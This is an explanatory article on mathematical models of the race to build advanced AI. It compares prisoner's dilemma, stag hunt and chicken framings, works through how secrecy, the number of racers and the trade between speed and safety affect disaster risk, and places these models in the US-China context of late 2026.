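# Arms-race models of advanced AI: how first-mover advantage and secrecy affect speed and safety

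## What an AI race model is and what it can tell you

An AI race model is a mathematical description of companies or states competing to be first to build a very capable AI system, where all of them face some danger from the way they build it. That system is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Economists and political scientists use these models to work out how fast the rivals will develop AI and how much care they will take.

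An AI race model produces conditional conclusions. For instance, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) concludes that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory nearly certain. This follows from its assumptions about how bad losing is and where the danger comes from, and it may not hold under other assumptions. The models are much weaker on dates and probabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives results in months and percentages, but presents them as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk.

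### Buildups of arms and races for a technology

The phrase "arms race" covers two different contests. In one, a buildup, states add to their stocks of a weapon that already exists. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described a buildup with a pair of equations. One state's stock of arms A changes at the rate dA/dt = pB − qA + r, where B is its rival's stock, and the equation for B is the same with A and B swapped. Here p measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, q how much cost restrains it, and r its standing grievance. The two stocks level off if q exceeds p and grow without limit if p exceeds q.

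A state reacts to what it believes about its rival, and that belief may be wrong. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast was based on estimates of factory capacity and was wrong, as Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, recounts.

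A technology race is a contest to be first to build something new. It has a finish line, and the winner may gain so much that it makes little sense to think of the rivals as bargaining over how to divide the gains. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that an arms buildup risks war and wasted money, while a technology race also risks accidents in the work itself, as when anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people in the city. They judge such accidents less likely than war but potentially far more damaging, and more within the racers' control, since a state can always slow its own research.

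Their main historical case is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged delay to allow more calculations. But uncertainty about German progress created pressure not to delay. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Applying a finding about military buildups to AI requires an argument. The best-known finding, that arms races lead to war, is uncertain even for military buildups. Early work by Richardson and others linked rapid arming to the outbreak of war, but later work found the link only for some kinds of arms race.

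### The parts of a race model

Anyone building a race model has to specify the players, the prize, each player's options, the source of risk, what each player knows, and the timing of moves.

Emery-Xu and colleagues fill these in as follows. Two states compete. Each has a research capability x somewhere between 0 and µ, the capability spread. Each picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system works without disaster if it wins. Safety costs speed, so performance in the race is k = x − s. State i then beats state j with probability

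P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

The number m is called decisiveness. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and as m grows the better performer becomes certain to win. If the winner's system works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much worse it is to lose to a successful rival than to win. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

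*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the firms speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The table labels them the stopping model and the pacing model.

| | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh, stopping model | Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model | Gan |
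|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two states | Two firms | Two firms | Several labs, three in the baseline |
| Prize | 1 for the winner, 1 − e for the loser | Continuing profits, higher for the more advanced firm | Continuing profits, higher for the more advanced firm | A commercial prize; earlier arrival improves the odds |
| Choice | Safety level s | When to stop for good | Speed at every moment | Share of computing power for capability research |
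| Risk | The winner's system fails with chance 1 − s | Grows as the leading firm advances, ends when both firms stop | Begins when the leading firm outruns safety research | Comes from every lab's research; safety knowledge lowers it |
| Information | Nobody knows any capability, or each knows its own, or all know all | Rivals see a stop at once, or late | Rivals see progress at once, or late | Labs keep their findings or publish them |
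| Timing | One choice each, made together | Continuous, no restarting | Continuous, with restarts | One lasting choice |

### Expected value, externality, dominant choice, equilibrium

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the expected value for state i is sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − e) × sⱼ × P(j wins).

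Suppose, for illustration, that i has safety 0.8 and its rival 0.6, and that i's capability is 0.2 higher, so their performances are equal and each wins half the time. With enmity e = 0.5, i's expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. If i cuts its safety to 0.6, its performance moves 0.2 ahead, and at m = 5 its chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Its expected value falls to 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.52. At e = 1, where losing to a successful rival is as bad as disaster, the same cut raises i's expected value from 0.40 to 0.44. The cut benefits i when e is above about 0.72, but it raises the chance of disaster from 30 to 40 percent at any level of enmity.

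An externality is a harm that one player's choice imposes on others and that the player ignores when choosing. Gan applies this idea to speed. A lab that develops faster gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard it adds. With three similar labs, each takes into account only about a third of the harm it causes.

In the stopping model, when risk is low compared with the profit from further development, continuing is a firm's dominant choice, meaning it is best whether or not the rival stops. At higher risk, neither choice is dominant. Each firm prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues, so the firms face a coordination problem.

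An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A model can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be good for any of the players. In the pacing model, pacing means holding capability near what safety work can handle. At intermediate levels of risk, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed, and also for both to pace. Both firms would usually prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. When a model has two equilibria like these, predicting that the firms will race requires a further reason to expect the racing equilibrium rather than the other.

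### From patent races to a disaster that everyone shares

AI race models descend directly from the economics of patents, where firms spend on research to reach an invention first. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the early models by Loury (1979) and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) related market structure to the speed of research through a single investment decision. Later models by Fudenberg and others (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1987) let firms observe and respond to each other's progress, which introduced preemption (moving early to shut a rival out), leapfrogging, and the discouragement of laggards who see little hope of catching up.

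AI race models keep most features of patent-race models but add a disaster that also harms the losers. A firm that drops out of a patent race loses what it spent on research but is no longer threatened by its rivals' work, whereas a firm that drops out of an AI race remains in danger as long as anyone else keeps racing. The shared danger also gives rivals a common interest. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm that pauses can rely to some degree on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, which has no equivalent in a patent race.

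### Three things that "secrecy" can mean

Secrecy may mean that a state's rivals do not know its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues study secrecy in this sense, comparing races in which no state knows any state's capability, even its own, races in which each state knows only its own, and races in which every state knows them all. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply to get ahead. On balance, races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when decisiveness is high.

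Rivals may also know roughly where a developer stands but not see its moves in time to respond. The pacing model includes a deployment lag, the time between a developer gaining a new capability and rivals being able to see it. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of development and the lag is six months. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces then gains 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 months of full-speed progress before the rival can react. A longer lag increases this gain.

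Finally, rivals may be unable to use your technology, however much they know about it. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. In that case, labs slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none can get ahead and each bears all the hazard its research adds. Real releases are later and less complete. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow closely. On this one analyst's estimate, cutting off access completely would roughly double the American lead.

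A lab can disclose some kinds of information and withhold others. It can publish test scores for the model it sells, say nothing about the one in training, and keep secret how both work. The claim that openness makes a race safer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is disclosed and to whom. For example, an outside evaluator working inside a lab can shorten the deployment lag without giving rivals any technology, whereas publishing research findings gives rivals the technology too.

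The models disagree about secrecy largely because they vary different kinds of it, but some disagreement remains even between models that vary the same kind. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals see each other's moves late. In the pacing model, a shorter lag makes restraint easier to sustain, or at worst no harder. In the stopping model, faster detection can at first prevent an early stop if the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

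### Who is racing in late 2026

The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are American. They compete with one another and with Chinese developers a few months behind. The two governments also compete, and the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips to protect its lead. Some of those racing now call for restraint. Anthropic has delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but the safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no limit on speed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed that same month to hold a regular dialogue. After their presidents met in China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said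 they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

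These players may not all be running the same race, although the models assume they are. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies promoted the story of a race with China partly to win contracts and lighter regulation, and that the story may misread Chinese priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other dimensions of progress. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, including 70 percent penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. If China mainly wants adoption, a model with a single finish line and the same enmity on both sides misdescribes one of its two main players.

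Experts who accept that there is a race disagree about what makes it dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses no common definition of a race. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is the speed itself, which rewards cutting corners. A model that leaves out either what states know about their rivals or the tradeoff between speed and safety therefore assumes an answer to this disagreement.

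### The choices, in order

A modeller has to settle the following, and the early choices constrain the later ones.

1. Which game the rivals are playing: whether each would race regardless, or would hold back if the other did.
2. How much speed a racer gives up for a given safety level s, and how many racers there are.
3. How large the first-mover advantage is, which means setting enmity e and decisiveness m.
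4. What the racers know about each other's capabilities, and how large the capability spread µ is.
5. Whether they choose once or respond to each other over time, as leader and laggard.
6. Whether they can decide for themselves to hide, reveal or share their progress.
7. Which ways out exist: agreements that each side can verify, signals of restraint, threats.
8. Which numbers go in, and where they come from.
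9. What behaviour, in experiments or in the conduct of real companies and states, would count against the result.

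## Choosing the game: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

People often name the game before specifying the payoffs. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*, a Hong Kong editorial, describes AI labs as trapped in a "classic prisoners' dilemma". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, also classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Whether AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they expect from each outcome, and modest changes in those expectations produce a different game.

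### One set of payoffs, four games

Suppose two states each choose to pause or to race. Pausing means developing slowly enough to avoid disaster, so one state still wins eventually. Payoffs are as before, with enmity e set at 0.6: a state gets 1 for winning and 0.4 for losing to a successful rival, and both get 0 in a disaster.

If both states pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, which is 1 − e/2. If only one races, it is certain to win but causes a disaster with probability d₁, so its expected payoff is 1 − d₁ and the other state's is 0.4 × (1 − d₁). If both race, each again wins half the time and the chance of disaster is d₂, so each has an expected payoff of 0.70 × (1 − d₂).

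The tables below differ only in d₁ and d₂. Each cell gives the payoff to the state choosing the row, then the payoff to its rival.

With d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.36, 0.90 |
| Race | 0.90, 0.36 | 0.56, 0.56 |

Each state does better by racing than by pausing, whether its rival pauses (0.90 rather than 0.70) or races (0.56 rather than 0.36). Both therefore race and expect 0.56 each, although each could expect 0.70 if both paused.

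With d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.60 |
| Race | 0.60, 0.24 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Each state now wants to do whatever its rival does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Compared with racing, pausing raises a state's payoff by 0.10 if its rival pauses and lowers its payoff by 0.11 if its rival races. A state should therefore pause if it thinks the probability of its rival pausing is above 0.11/0.21, or about 52 percent.

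With d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.7, it is chicken.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.36, 0.90 |
| Race | 0.90, 0.36 | 0.21, 0.21 |

In chicken, each state would like to race alone but prefers to pause if its rival is certain to race. In equilibrium, unless the states choose at random, one races and the other pauses. Each therefore has a reason to commit visibly to racing before the other does.

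With d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.8, pausing is the dominant choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.60 |
| Race | 0.60, 0.24 | 0.14, 0.14 |

Two comparisons determine which of the three games applies. If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when 1 − d₁ > 1 − e/2, which simplifies to d₁ < e/2. If the rival races, racing is better when (1 − d₂)(1 − e/2) > (1 − d₁)(1 − e).

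| | Racing pays against a racer | Pausing pays against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing pays against a pauser** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Pausing pays against a pauser** | Stag hunt | Pausing is dominant |

Breaking a mutual pause is advantageous when the lone racer's risk is below 10 percent at e = 0.2, 30 percent at e = 0.6 and 50 percent at e = 1. A modeller who is sure that a lone racer would run a 20 percent risk therefore still needs to know how bad losing is to identify the game.

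The race is a game of chicken only if a second racer adds a great deal of danger. That is unlikely if the only danger is a fault in the winner's system, because only one system wins. It is more likely if the two racers might go to war, or if each might have an accident during the race.

A prisoner's dilemma also requires that both sides do better when both hold back than when both race, and a model may not meet this condition. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who develop safely earn 1 each. Ignoring risk, the game is a deadlock, because both players do better when both develop unsafely. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the chance that accumulated risk wipes out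 an unsafe player's earnings. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe players only when p is above 9/68, or about 13 percent.

The editorial argues that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma because Anthropic and OpenAI cannot slow down alone without ceding ground to rivals, but that would also be true in a stag hunt. To show that it is a prisoner's dilemma, one would have to show that a lab would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped. The distinction matters for policy because an agreement in a stag hunt holds once each side is confident that the other is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that confidence makes cheating attractive, so the agreement also needs penalties. People who mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will find out when an agreement collapses despite mutual trust. The opposite mistake is harder to notice because it leads people to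 dismiss an agreement that would have held.

### If somebody is bound to build it

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the most explicit case for the prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. A baseline country beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Both countries have the same estimates of these quantities.

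Against a baseline rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also reduces the country's payoff by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is worth more than c, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if it is worth less. The model therefore allows both games, though the report's title mentions only one. For example, if A = 1, B = 0.4 (to match e = 0.6) and x = 0.1, the gain is worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so c = 0.1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and c = 0.3 gives a stag hunt.

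If its rival is accelerating, a country bears the shared cost c whether or not it accelerates too. Holding back would make it no safer and would give up the prize, and this is the strongest part of the argument for racing. But it assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second accelerating country raises the shared cost from 0.1 to more than 0.34, the added danger outweighs the 0.24 that country gains by accelerating, and the game becomes chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic under their own payoffs, but they list a cost that rises when both accelerate as one of the changes that could alter the game.

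The temptation to accelerate also depends on two other assumptions. One is that one of the two countries is certain to get AGI, so each has an even chance of losing if both show restraint. The other is that arriving first is better than arriving second. If a latecomer could copy cheaply enough for B to exceed A, improving the odds of arriving first would lower a country's expected payoff, and the baseline strategy would be best whatever its rival did.

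Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both stay on the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If we ignore for now any income earned before AGI, a country that accelerates first gains only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival responds, but it brings on the cost c no matter when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival in each round is a, restraint holds when c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B). With c = 0.1, which gave a prisoner's dilemma in the single-choice version, restraint holds as long as a is below 0.1/0.24, or about 42 percent.

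A "round" in this calculation is the time a rival needs to notice acceleration and respond. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that time, the temptation to accelerate is a tenth of what it would be in a one-shot game. Restraint is also easier to sustain if, before AGI arrives, two careful countries earn more from ordinary AI than two accelerating ones would. It is harder to sustain if a country that accelerates alone immediately earns a large amount.

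Repeated play does not make cooperation easier in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models competition between the United States and China as a series of games. In the one-shot version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two RAND publications therefore disagree about repetition but agree that a large enough shared danger can change the game.

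### If restraint means that nobody builds it

Katzke and Futerman (2024) start *The Manhattan Trap* from the premises of people who want the United States to race. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, that states are rational and put their own survival first, and that states understand what is at stake. They argue that these premises imply that racing is dangerous even for the state that is ahead.

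A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed country would give rivals a reason to attack the project building it before it was finished. The system would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, which would be most likely during the sudden leap in capability that a decisive advantage requires. Whoever did control it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, which in the United States could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

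A state that accepted all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected a rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. (Their table, read in the usual order with the row player's payoff first, swaps the 2 and the 0. That would make restraint dominant and contradict their text.)

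On those payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent (1/9) confident that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. But the stag hunt worked out earlier required 52 percent confidence. The threshold is lower here because their table gives mutual restraint a much larger advantage over racing alone (10 to 2, compared with 0.70 to 0.60 in the earlier game). Their numbers are illustrative, so the 11 percent is not an estimate.

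Katzke and Futerman differ more deeply from Abraham and colleagues on what a pause leads to. They assume that under mutual restraint nobody has superintelligence and the world stays roughly as it is. Suppose that outcome is worth 0, a win is worth 1, and a disaster is k times as bad as a win is good. A state that breaks the pause and is certain to win the race then expects (1 − d₁) − k × d₁, where d₁ is the lone racer's risk of disaster. This is negative when d₁ is above 1/(1 + k). A mutual pause is therefore stable once that risk passes 20 percent if disaster is four times as bad as winning is good, or 5 percent if it is nineteen times as bad.

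The loser's payoff does not appear in this calculation, because nobody loses while both sides pause. This is probably the best argument against using the prisoner's dilemma as the default model. The usual argument for racing is that it would be terrible if the other side won. That justifies racing against a rival that is racing, but not breaking a pause that the rival is keeping, provided the pause lasts. If the pause only postpones the contest, the fear of losing matters again, as in the condition d₁ < e/2. Real pauses probably fall between a lasting ban and a slower race, since states that stop keep most of what they need to start again.

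Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state that cares only about survival still builds superintelligence. The United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build if it does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control, so it builds. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, which therefore depends heavily on what each state believes about the other.

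### How bad disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May, calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Each of two states either races, with safety level s = 0.85, or pauses, with s = 1. The chance of winning follows the contest function of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with decisiveness m equal to 1/σ. The leader starts ahead in capability by Δ, and racing while the rival pauses shifts the gap by 0.15 in the racer's favor. The winner's advantage, W, is the same quantity as enmity e. The preprint describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in its formula, so σ sets how much luck decides the winner.

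The main change from earlier models is the value of disaster. It is now −C, where C can be larger than the value of winning. For two equally capable states, pausing pays against a rival that pauses when

C > e × [1 − exp(−0.15/σ)] / 0.30 − 1,

and it pays against a rival that races when

C > 0.85 × e × [exp(0.15/σ) − 1] / 0.30 − 1.

| Enmity e | Decisiveness m | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Pausing is dominant |
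|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 10 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | C above 5.91 |
| 1 | 5 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | C above 2.16 |

At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is worth 0, so C = 1.59 means that disaster is 1.59 times as far below losing as winning is above it. A state that considers human extinction much worse than subordination to a rival could easily have a C that high. Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded states consider the two equally bad, which makes C = 0 and racing the dominant strategy. They would race in this contest because even a mutual pause ends with one state on top. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on restraint meaning that nobody builds superintelligence.

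Pausing alone can be worthwhile in this model. At m = 10, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time, and if it wins there is no disaster. Pausing therefore cuts the overall risk from 15 percent to about 12.3 percent, which is worth a lower chance of winning if C is large enough. Pausing alone is never worthwhile in the model of Abraham and colleagues, because the full cost c applies as soon as anyone accelerates, whoever wins, so one state's restraint doesn't reduce the risk.

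A lead in capability can produce an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. With Δ = 0.2, e = 1 and m = 10, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause even against a racing rival once C is above 1.35. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.56, because a pausing leader gives it a chance to catch up. Subversion therefore occurs between those two values. Above 3.56, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome, so the two states have no coordination problem.

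The model shows more clearly when careful development is stable than when a ban is, because its "moratorium" ends with one state holding a safe superintelligence and, in the model, pausing removes all of the risk. The 15 percent risk from racing is also only loosely supported by its source, a set of expert surveys. In the largest of these, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Those answers reflect how dangerous researchers think advanced AI is overall, but the model requires an estimate of how much of the danger racing adds.

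### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, and Roussel and colleagues all assume that both sides see the danger the same way. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows concern spreading among researchers, the public and parts of government, but the models depend on the beliefs of the people who decide whether to race.

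The American and Chinese leaders disagree in public about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that whoever wins AI wins, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control". Such statements are not a reliable guide to each side's payoffs. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the US government does regard AI as risky but puts competition with China first. She also said that Beijing rejects calls to slow down because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

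To see the effect of disagreement, suppose that in the earlier example one state is worried and believes d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.5, while the other is doubtful and believes d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.2. Each cell below gives the worried state's payoff and then the doubtful state's, calculated from their own beliefs.

| | Doubtful state pauses | Doubtful state races |
|---|---|---|
| Worried state pauses | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.90 |
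| Worried state races | 0.60, 0.36 | 0.35, 0.56 |

The doubtful state races whatever its rival does. The worried state would have kept a mutual pause, but if its rival is certain to race, it expects 0.35 from racing and 0.24 from pausing. It therefore races too, even though it believes that the chance of disaster is one half. Both states would prefer a mutual pause. A promise from the worried state to pause would not change this outcome, because the doubtful state would take advantage of it. For a mutual pause to hold, the doubtful state would have to become convinced that d₁ is above 0.30, or face a penalty of more than 0.20 for racing alone.

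Greater worry on one side does not solve the problem. If the worried state believes d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.8, it pauses whatever the other state does, and the more optimistic state races alone and builds the system. If the worried state's estimates are right, the chance of disaster is then 40 percent.

This is also a weak point in *The Manhattan Trap*, whose case for cooperation depends on states understanding both the military value of superintelligence and its dangers. A state that believes in the military value but dismisses the dangers has all the motives to race that Katzke and Futerman describe and lacks the motives to stop.

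Two worried states can also end up racing if neither knows that the other is worried. Suppose both hold the stag-hunt beliefs, but each thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that its rival does, and expects a rival without those beliefs to race. Each is then at most 50 percent confident that the other will pause, but would need to be 52 percent confident to pause itself, so both race. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, each would need to be only 11 percent confident, and mutual pausing would be an equilibrium.

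## Setting the trade between speed and safety, and the number of racers

The games in the previous section took the chance of disaster as given. In a real race, the racers determine it by choosing how much care to take, so a modeller has to decide what they give up by being careful. Most models assume they give up speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, calling careless development "faster and easier" than careful development.

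### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues and many others later extended. It has the same capability x, safety level s, score x − s and payoffs as the Emery-Xu model, with every capability between 0 and µ equally likely. But it allows any number of teams, n, and the team with the highest score always wins, as if decisiveness m were infinite.

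Only the winner's safety directly affects the outcome. A team that takes no precautions and loses does harm only by pushing its rivals to take fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues first solve the model for the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought this was close to the truth, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

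To find the equilibrium, suppose all teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Then let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. The team's own capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width µ, so the chance of such a near miss is ε/µ, however many rivals there are.
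- Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth se. The gain from the cut is ε × se/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if µ/(en) is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

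If µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams both have safety 0.9, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.009 and loses 0.005, so it benefits from the cut. Both teams keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where the gain has also fallen to 0.005. With five teams, a team loses only 0.002 from the same cut, and safety falls to 0.2. The disaster risk is therefore 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

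| Capability spread µ | Enmity e | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 90% |

Only the ratio of the capability spread (µ) to enmity (e) matters, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the spread. The teams take full precautions as long as the number of teams is no greater than µ/e.

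Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret µ as how hard the system is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe. At µ = 1, going from no precautions to full precautions lowers a team's score by the gap in capability between the most and least capable possible teams. At µ = 0.5, it lowers the score by twice that gap. Armstrong and colleagues think that technology largely determines µ, though funders could favor approaches in which taking risks gains little. They see more room to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

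Bova and colleagues show how firms might reduce e through a windfall clause, a contract in which they promise in advance to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Suppose two firms with µ = 1 and e = 1 each pledge half, and value a donated dollar at half of one they keep. The winner then gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the loser gets 0.25 instead of nothing. The loser's payoff is now two-thirds lower than the winner's, so e falls to 2/3 and safety rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Each firm's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.375, even though the winner gives away half its profits. The calculation assumes that the winner keeps its promise, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might have the power to escape it.

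### Safety as a share of the budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the handicap with limited resources that each firm splits between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

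A simplified version shows how this works. (Its formulas are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.) Each of n equal firms spends a share z of its resources on speed. Its chance of winning is its part of all the money spent on speed, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is z. Winning is worth 1, losing to a successful rival 0, and disaster −1 for everyone. Firm i therefore expects

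[zᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ) − the sum of z² over its rivals] / [the sum of z over all firms].

Each firm picks the z that maximises this, and in equilibrium z = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and disaster risk | Payoff from racing | Payoff from dropping out while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 28.6% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31.0% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

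A firm that moves money from safety to speed raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals', but it bears the extra danger only if it wins. As the number of firms rises, each firm's chance of winning falls, so it has less reason to spend on safety.

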